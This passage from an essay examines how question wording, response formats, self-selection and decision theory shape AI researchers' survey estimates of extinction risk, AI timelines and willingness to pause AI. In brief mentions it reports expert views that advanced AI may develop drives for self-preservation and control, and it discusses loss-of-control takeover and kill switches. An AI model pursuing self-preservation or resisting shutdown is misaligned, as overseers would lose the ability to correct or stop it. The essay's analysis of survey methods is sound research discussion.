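where s(A) is the support for A. Spelling out the parts of an event brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole, and usually more. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. The mean estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. Other students, who judged the components separately, gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

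Suppose that, for some respondent, "AI causes extinction" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause extinction" has a support of 19. The judged probability of extinction is then 1/20, or 5%. If the questioner instead describes an AI takeover, an AI-designed plague and an automated war, their combined support might be 2, which raises the probability to 2/21, or 9.5%. If the questioner instead lists ways for things to go well or indifferently, and this doubles the support for survival to 38, the probability falls to 1/39, or 2.6%.

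ESPAI's five-outcome question unpacks the alternative in this way, with four separate entries for futures that are not extremely bad, where a direct question has only an unstated "no". Support theory and partition dependence therefore both predict the lower mean, and we can't tell from the ESPAI results which one explains it. Support theory may also help explain the higher estimates, discussed earlier, for extinction through loss of control.

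The medians moved much less. The median was 5% for the five-outcome question, the same as for two of the three direct ones, and 38% of researchers gave at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% for the direct questions. Grace and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that most people who chose "extremely bad" had extinction or something equally severe in mind. They may be right, but medians at round numbers can hide large changes in the answers. The gap in the means must come largely from people who gave high numbers. At least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more on the main direct question, while only about one in ten gave 25% or more on the five-outcome question. Some may have typed 50% to mean "no idea" when they had one box to fill, and spread their uncertainty across the boxes when they had five.

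The two formats even disagree about whether researchers became less worried between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| Question | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes: "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% |
| Direct: AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Direct: inability to control AI causes it | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The first row shows concern falling by a third in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, while the other rows show almost no change. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Only 149 people answered the main direct question in 2022, but if concern on that question had also fallen by a third, the 2023 mean should have been about 10%, far below the actual one. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but participants from the two in the earlier survey had very similar opinions to the rest. Anyone who wants to know whether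 experts are growing more or less worried should therefore check that the trend appears in more than one question format.

### Years, tasks and occupations

ESPAI's forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task also depend on the question's format. Half the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half were given three dates, 10, 20 and 40 years away, and estimated the probability for each. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) calls the first the quantile format and the second the probability format. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% at 17 years for the group that estimated years and at 34 years for the group that estimated probabilities.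 The earlier ESPAI surveys found a difference in the same direction.

A pull towards 50% doesn't obviously explain this. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance reaches 50% in twenty years. The pull would raise their answer for ten years and lower it for forty, but it would not change their answer for twenty.

Anchoring seems a more promising explanation. If the question mentions "40 years", a researcher may take it as a hint that forty years is a reasonable time to wait. A researcher who first has to name the year when the chance reaches 10% will probably name an early one, and may not move far enough from it when naming the year for 50%. This is only a conjecture, since the survey did not vary the dates or the order of the probabilities.

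Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate either. They gave the two equal weight, which produced their headline year of 2047. If they had used only one, they would have published roughly 2040 or 2057.

In principle, researchers can test which formats work better by using questions with known answers. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled what each participant saw, so every question had a correct answer. They found that ordinary people could be highly accurate, but their accuracy depended strongly on how they were asked. A format that works well for numbers people have just seen might still work badly for questions about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

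The gap between tasks and occupations is larger. The combined forecast for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

The two sets of questions differed in more than that one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers separately, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific cases may have shifted the overall forecast. Support theory would predict a shift towards later dates, because each job that seems hard to automate adds support to "not yet". But only respondents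 asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and some respondents may have thought occupations involve more physical work. Asking some people about all occupations before mentioning any particular job would show how much the examples contribute.

Unlike answers to the extinction questions, answers to the timeline questions all moved in the same direction between 2022 and 2023. The forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. For tasks, even the question format that produced the later date gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Researchers clearly came to expect faster progress, but how much faster depends on the question.

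### A share of votes read as a probability

Sometimes respondents, or the people who write up their answers, mistake one question for another. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts' forecasts. The first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the researchers had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario over "slow" and "moderate" ones as the best match for what had happened, not how likely the rapid scenario was.

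A forecast share of votes can differ a great deal from a probability. A panelist might think rapid progress has only a 5% chance, but also expect one in five colleagues to misjudge whatever happens. That panelist expects 80% of the panel to report rapid progress if it happens and 20% to report it if it doesn't, so the expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. Someone who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same answer if they thought rapid progress had a 23% chance, so the published figure is compatible with both views.

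Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, first spotted the problem. Another reader, who writes as titotal, worked it out in detail and raised it with the institute. Titotal found that the report contained three versions of the question. The main text treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress, a footnote described them as probabilities that panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and the questionnaire called for the share of panelists who would choose it. If the report's own writers could mix these up, respondents probably did too, especially since the scenarios filled more than three pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

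The institute had a good reason for the odd wording. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the votes, so the researchers can score the forecasts for accuracy. Karger also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error did not greatly affect them. That seems fair, but correcting the text can't show what respondents had in mind. Some of the respondents behind the 23% probably gave a share of votes and others a probability.

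Respondents also misread short questions like this. In ESPAI, 196 participants, about 7%, gave probabilities that fell over time, though a milestone cannot be less likely to arrive within twenty years than within ten.

### Should experts move less?

The odds experiment's result may not apply to experts, because its subjects were members of the public who had probably never thought about the question. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, argued that most of the tournament's experts had already formed considered views, so the format would affect them less. Superforecasters should also be better at converting between odds and percentages.

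Grace and colleagues accept that example odds might lower their participants' estimates somewhat, but think the researchers' expertise and quantitative training may reduce the effect. They also report that participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, so they conclude that more examples of risks would be unlikely to make the estimates radically lower.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who find the risk alarming have more reason to think about it, so their high estimates may have led to the extra thought rather than resulted from it. A high estimate also need not be stable, since a researcher could spend years studying whether advanced AI would be dangerous without ever comparing that danger to that of a lightning strike.

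There is better evidence that experts' general outlook is stable. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the XPT did little to move either side. People who had made up their views on the spot would presumably have been easier to persuade. But an expert can firmly believe that AI is a serious danger, whatever the counterarguments, and still have only a loose idea of whether "serious" means 3% or 0.03%.

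When researchers have varied the wording of questions for experts, the answers have changed by far less than a factor of 750,000. In ESPAI, changing the question format doubled the forecast time until machines outperform people at every task, and asking about occupations instead of tasks roughly quadrupled it. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,329 participants how much society should prioritise AI safety research. For some of them, the examples of such research also included work on bias and fairness. The two groups gave nearly identical answers, with no detectable difference. But none of these tests involved a list of rare events or a switch from percentages to odds.

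The briefing on AI risk that XPT participants received may have anchored their answers, because it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median for extinction by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both groups had the same briefing, so the list can't explain the difference between them, though it may have raised both medians.

According to Rodriguez and Harris, the institute had not tried the odds format with example events on either superforecasters or experts as of September 2024. A reader who replied to the institute's employee pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous, and imagined estimates falling by a factor of 1,000 for superforecasters and 10,000 for experts. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. Both groups would consider extinction by AI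 extremely unlikely, and the eightfold disagreement between them would almost disappear.

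## Does the question create the opinion it reports?

A respondent who has no estimate in mind has to build one from whatever is in the question, which would explain why a new response format can change the answers so much. Some critics of ESPAI think this happens to AI researchers too, and that asking them about extinction gives them the idea. Pollsters have worried about the same thing since the 1960s and have run experiments on it.

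### Opinions about laws nobody has heard of

The political scientist Philip Converse found the problem in interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. On a typical policy question like this, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin. Answers to the electric power question differed no more over four years than over two. If people had been changing their minds, the difference should have grown with time. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority had firm opinions and that most of the others were answering more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

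The overall results stayed fairly steady because people who switched in one direction cancelled out those who switched in the other. The same could be true of ESPAI. Its median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but individual researchers could still give a different number each time they answer.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that Converse had blamed respondents for the vagueness of the questions. Someone who wants public electricity and private housing has firm opinions but no good way to answer Converse's question, and might well answer it differently on different days. Questions about doom are at least as vague, so an unstable answer wouldn't prove that the respondent has no view.

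A cleaner test is to ask about something nobody can have a view on. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion, no more than about one in ten did. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with real but obscure legislation. About three in ten Americans gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978 when asked directly, but only about one in ten did when interviewers mentioned that they might not have one.

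These people weren't necessarily answering at random. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues distinguish a "mental coin-flip" from answering based on an attempt to "impute a meaning" to the unfamiliar question. Schuman and Presser thought many of their respondents had guessed from the law's name what it did, then given their opinion of what they had guessed.

AI researchers who are asked about the risk of extinction may have to guess how AI would cause it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in early 2024, he complained that the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the imagined AI can do. A respondent who has never considered the matter might picture the plot of a film and estimate how likely that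 is.

### Letting people say they have no opinion

Offering "no opinion" as an answer doesn't seem to filter out made-up opinions. If it did, the remaining answers should be more consistent over time and respond more sensibly to relevant changes in the question. In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this in nine experiments across three household surveys and found neither improvement. People with less education and people putting little effort into the survey were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and people chose it more often towards the end. Many of them probably had opinions but avoided the effort of working them out.

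This became the conventional wisdom, but *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) argues that it should be reassessed because the data came from face-to-face and telephone interviews conducted around 1990. People also choose "don't know" for reasons other than ignorance or laziness. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists several, including mixed feelings and uncertainty about what the scale points mean. An AI researcher who has thought hard about extinction and can't decide between 1% and 30% might choose it too, and a survey that excluded everyone who chose it would lose some of its best-informed respondents.

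ESPAI participants could skip every question except the five-outcome question described earlier. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, cites this high answer rate in a reply to critics, *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, as evidence that unconcerned researchers were not dropping out when they reached the questions about risk. It is good evidence of that, but it can't show that the respondents had opinions, since people also answer questions about laws that don't exist, and these respondents expected $50 for completing a survey.

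### What one thing most worries you about AI?

If closed questions suggest answers to respondents, open questions should show what respondents already had in mind. In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported an experiment in which respondents named the most important problem facing the United States. Only about 2% of those who answered in their own words named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Another group heard a list of those four problems and was invited to name a different one if they preferred, but 60% chose one from the list.

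Open questions can mislead as well. Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important national or world event or change of the past fifty years. Only about 1% of people named the invention of the computer unprompted, but 30% chose it from a list. They probably already believed that computers matter, but had been thinking of wars and assassinations until the list reminded them that an invention counted.

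For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London spent a month in the summer of 2024 surveying AI researchers with the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint archive since 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. After removing unfinished surveys and those without consent, they had 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the question.

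One researcher sorted a tenth of these answers into 65 categories. The team then revised these to 51 categories and coded all the answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, which the team reports as 3%.

| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
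| Whom they asked | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of AI preprints |
| Emails | 18,459 that arrived | 99,516 |
| Responses | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The one thing that most worries you |
| Result | Median of 5% on the main question | 3.4% named existential risk |

The two results don't contradict each other, because naming a chief worry is different from estimating a probability. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain that AI is already spreading false information. The researcher may well name false information, because it is happening now. If everyone in the field answered this way, nobody would name existential risk and the median probability would still be 5%. Conversely, people who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% might all name it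 as their chief worry, because they can think of nothing worse.

O'Donovan and colleagues' closed questions show how much an open question leaves out. They also gave researchers a list of possible negative impacts, taken from a survey of the British public, and let them pick more than one. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% picked misinformation and 65% picked the use of personal data without consent. Yet when the open question asked for their one chief worry, only 8.8% named misinformation and 4% named privacy. The 8.8% figure doesn't mean that the other 91% are unconcerned about misinformation, and the 3.4% for existential risk should be read the same way. On misinformation, at least, the two surveys agree quite well, since 86% of ESPAI respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

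The 3.4% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They put 4% of answers under "alignment and control", 2% under "advanced AI" and 1% under "disempowerment", and ESPAI's main question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 10.4%, since some answers may have had several of these codes. That is about the same share as for malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues do combine categories when they report that nearly 25% of answers concerned some form of bad or careless use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

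O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence, but a ranking of worries doesn't show that. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although the team didn't define that term.

Still, it is odd that so few people named extinction if half the field gives it at least a 5% chance. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and someone who firmly believed that number would surely mention it. One explanation is that many researchers gave 5% as an answer to the survey question but don't hold that belief outside the survey.

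A less damaging explanation is that people rarely think about distant dangers unless a question prompts them to. In a 2009 experiment, Yeager, Larson and Krosnick randomly varied the wording of an open question among American adults. When asked for the most important problem facing the country today, about 49% said the economy or unemployment and 1% said the environment or global warming, according to ScienceBlog. Others were asked which future problem would be the most serious for the world if nobody acted to prevent it, and their most common answer was the environment or global warming. Larson suggested in The Stanford Daily's *Either way you put it?* that people may expect global warming to be a big problem but assume that society will deal with it. The UCL question is in the present tense and doesn't mention the future, so it is probably closer to the first wording.

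Nuclear war is a closer parallel. In 2020 the Red Cross published a survey of millennials in which just over half thought a nuclear attack in the next ten years was more likely than not. CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal* describes how the same survey's respondents ranked nuclear war far down their list of important issues. They gave a far higher probability than 5%, to a nearer danger, and still mostly worried about corruption and unemployment. Their probability of nuclear attack may have been a non-attitude too. But people commonly stay silent about remote catastrophes, so the AI researchers' silence about extinction doesn't by itself show that they made up the 5%.

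### Who takes part

Even if every respondent has a real opinion, the people who respond may differ from those who don't. About 85% of the researchers invited to take part in ESPAI didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. He thought almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk properly.

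Dietterich is right that not everyone accepts the assumption. In the UCL survey, 24% of researchers disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. But ESPAI's three direct questions about extinction don't include the assumption, and they produced higher average estimates than the five-outcome question, which does. So the assumption can't explain the high headline figures. The doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace mostly concedes it. She calls the answers guesses, but says they are worth having because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

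Grace and colleagues kept their invitation deliberately vague, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They first tested the payment on a small group, and offered it to everyone after it substantially raised the response rate. Other researchers have stated their purpose openly. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce the letter they sent more than a decade earlier to the 100 most-cited people in AI. It said that the results would go into Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. Twenty-nine of the 100 responded. A candid letter gives sceptics a reason to reply, but it also lets everyone decide whether to reply based on their views.

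ESPAI's invitation emails were only partly vague, because they linked to earlier surveys that had received a lot of press. Grace and colleagues therefore checked for bias afterwards by comparing public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people, who have less email to answer, which fits the lower response rate among highly cited researchers. These differences don't seem to affect the extinction estimates much. For example, academics and industry researchers had the same median.

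But a comparison of careers can't show how many people stayed away because of their opinions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals. She thinks that figure is too high and would have little effect anyway. Suppose that one in ten non-respondents declined because of their views and would have given less than 5%, and that the rest would have answered like the respondents. The true median would then be the answer 45% of the way up the sorted list of responses instead of halfway. That answer is still 5% on the five-outcome question, because only 42% of respondents gave less.

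The margin is not large, however. By the same calculation, the median would fall below 5% if about one in six non-respondents had declined for this reason. In 2024 Grace gave people a link for explaining why they didn't want to take part. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research. That is one in six, but a dozen volunteers from tens of thousands of invitations can't establish the real share. Even at one in six, the median would be only slightly below 5%, so Dietterich and those who think like him would have to be much more numerous for their refusals to have turned a negligible estimate into a substantial one.

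Any such bias may be worse in the UCL survey, which offered no payment. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while Grace's figure of 4% counts only the responses in the final analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that some self-selection is likely.

### Experts who have hardly thought about it

Grace's best argument against bias comes from the respondents who had thought least about the subject. ESPAI asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey because they feel strongly about it, so the 5% median does not depend on committed worriers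 taking part.

Unfortunately, we would also expect to see this if the question had created the opinion. Researchers who can't remember thinking about the subject still gave a number, and it was a round one. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. They are more likely to hold a considered belief, but they are also the group in which self-selection is most likely. Grace's argument relies on this group, which removes the problem of opinions created by the question but leaves the argument exposed to self-selection.

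Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines how much experts know about the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that Field had attended. Participants rated their familiarity with several terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

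In Field's survey, 21% of participants knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it therefore understates how familiar it was. Some participants may also have had the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. And 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory, so many participants were unfamiliar with technical terms from their own field too.

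People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from ignorance of the safety literature than from disagreement with it. If so, many low estimates of the risk are uninformed and would rise if the people who gave them read more.

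As with the amount of thought in ESPAI, the influence could also run the other way, with worried people reading more about the risk. A few become safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. Safety researchers were a small part of Field's sample, but they disagreed strongly with the claim that the risks are overstated, and the correlation is weak enough that they could account for much of it. Field also acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

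In an experiment in Field's survey, participants read one of four short passages (three warnings about AI or other technologies and one ordinary news article about AI) and rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have made people more concerned. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because just 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, and a five-minute excerpt teaches much less than the wider literature would.

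Experts who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Random answers wouldn't produce this consistency, and Converse found little of it in the general public's opinions. Many of these experts therefore probably had a general outlook on AI before Field contacted them, even if they had never turned it into a probability.

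## What does it show if an expert would press a button that stops AI?

Whether an expert would press a button that stops AI depends on their values and on what the button would do, as well as on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Elementary decision theory shows how much each factor can matter.

### When a permanent stop is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if development continues, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit if it doesn't. Both *L* and *B* are relative to a world in which AI development has stopped for good. A person who maximises expected value weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. Such a person presses a permanent stop button if

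*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

or, rearranged, if

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The fraction on the right is the person's threshold. It is 1/21, or 4.8%, for an expert who considers the loss 20 times as large as the benefit, and 1/6, or 16.7%, for one who considers it five times as large. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the first would press the button and the second would not.

Two experts can also give the same answer while disagreeing widely about the risk. If both consider the loss from a catastrophe 100 times as large as the benefit of AI, each would press the button if they put the chance of catastrophe above about 1%. Both would therefore press it even if one put the chance at 2% and the other at 60%.

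Pressing the button therefore shows only that the expert's credence is above their own threshold, which remains unknown. When the credence is known, the answer is better evidence of values. If an expert who reasons this way gives a probability of 10% and refuses to press, they must consider the loss less than nine times as large as the benefit. Russell, who would argue that all the benefits of AI aren't worth a 1% chance of extinction, must consider the loss at least 99 times as large, unless he thinks it wrong to take such a gamble at any odds.

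### Refusing to stop at 90%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a serious case that the benefit is larger than the loss. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

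In this model, a catastrophe takes 40 years of life from the average person and success adds 1,360. Building AI therefore raises life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe is above 1,360/1,400, or 97%, so someone could think AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone and still refuse to stop it. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

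The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. Even with the 1,400 years, it would be about 44% if people cared 3% less about each successive year, a discount rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper. Bostrom also points out that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so they probably don't value a life 35 times as long 35 times as much.

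The most important assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only existing people count. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts all future generations, provided the delays make extinction less likely. A note at the top of the paper's forum version emphasises that it leaves out important factors that affect which timeline is best overall. The note does not reassure Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But even a reader who rejects Bostrom's values can see that someone who holds them could refuse to press a stop button at almost any P(doom).

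### A pause depends on what the delay achieves

The rule for a permanent stop treats *p* as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objected to imagining AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Pausing is one such action, so a pause button needs a different rule.

Suppose a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *p′*, at a cost *c* that includes the deaths of people who would have lived if cures had come sooner. Turning a catastrophe into a success is worth *B* + *L*, so the pause is worth it if

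(*p* − *p′*)(*B* + *L*) > *c*

Whether an expert should press depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is to begin with. Suppose one expert expects a pause to reduce the risk from 60% to 59%, and another expects it to reduce the risk from 6% to 3%. If a pause sacrifices value equal to 2% of *B* + *L*, the second expert should press and the first shouldn't. An observer who took pressing as a sign of worry would wrongly conclude that the second expert thinks the risk is higher.

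Bostrom's paper includes a model of how long to wait. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a constant rate *r*, while people continue to die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. The delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives the following delays:

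| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

So three people who all put the risk at 50% could want no pause, a pause of four years, or one of more than nine. Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths if safety research is very slow, and a short pause is enough if it is very fast. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects fast safety progress would even want a longer pause than someone at 50% who expects hardly any.

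In a more detailed version of the model, safety research progresses fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence is built, because researchers can then study that system directly. Bostrom therefore tends to favour building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Anyone who agrees with him would refuse a button that stops AI today but might press one that stops it just before full deployment. A survey that offers only the first button would record this person as opposed to stopping AI.

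Caring about humanity as a whole doesn't always favour a long wait either, because humanity faces other dangers in the meantime. Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder considers any such estimate very speculative, but was surprised by how easily it could turn out to be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

### What the imagined button leaves open

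People who ask stop-button questions rarely explain how the stop would work. An expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and consider the loss 20 times as large as the benefit. In the table below, the benefit of success is set to 1, and the costs and effects are invented.

| What the button does | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Cost | Net value of pressing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
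| Ends AI development everywhere, by magic | 0% | 0 | +1.1 | Yes |
| Ends it everywhere, through mass surveillance | 0% | 1.5 | −0.4 | No |
| Pauses every developer for five years, and safety research catches up | 6% | 0.2 | +0.64 | Yes |
| Pauses every developer for five years, and a reckless race follows | 11% | 0.2 | −0.41 | No |
| Stops one company, whose rivals take its place | 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 | No |

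The expert answers yes twice and no three times without changing their mind about the risk.

The scope of the stop probably matters most. If only one company stops, the risk may hardly fall, and it may rise if that company was more careful than its rivals. Hassabis gave this as one reason for not signing the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought only the signatories would have stopped, and that a useful pause would need the whole world, including China.

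He also worried that chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium on AI. Eventually, he argued, a talented programmer at home would have as much computing power as a data centre, and many unknown developers would replace today's few leading ones, who at least know each other. Bostrom lists the same danger among many ways a pause could backfire. He adds that a pause might exempt the military and push AI work out of civilian hands, or come so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

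A stop can last until a condition is met, rather than for a fixed time or forever. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would last until people can develop superintelligence safely. Experts asked about this halt would be judging very different options if one expected it to last ten years and another expected it never to end. Bostrom says a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, so even a button labelled "pause" carries some chance of a permanent stop.

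The imaginary button also works without enforcement, whereas a real halt would need inspectors. The proposed agreement describes ways to locate and monitor the world's AI chips. When Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AI panel*. Someone could share Hendrycks's view of the danger and still find that much surveillance unacceptable.

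An expert's answer may also depend on who controls the button. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between AI companies is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the executive calling for a slowdown runs the company that is winning the race. A reader persuaded by Karpf might press the button if an elected government controlled it but refuse if Amodei did.

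Respondents may picture shutting down a running AI system rather than ending AI development. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked specialists in September 2026 about switches that would shut down a running system in an emergency. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation said that a local switch is technically trivial, since one can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible. Shutting down a dangerous system is a much smaller step than ending the development of new ones, and even people who consider the overall risk negligible might want the ability to shut one down.

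### Stop buttons and start buttons

A stop button also makes stopping the active choice. If nobody does anything, AI development continues, and people tend to favour whatever happens when they do nothing.

Part of this is *status quo bias*, a preference for an option because it is already in place. In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine they had inherited money and had to choose an investment. People chose an investment more often when they were told the money was already in it.

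*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described an imaginary epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but sometimes kill. Many people refused the vaccine even when it would kill far fewer children than the disease. Someone deciding whether to press a button that permanently stops AI may likewise feel more responsible for deaths from diseases AI could have cured if they press it than for a catastrophe they fail to prevent if they don't.

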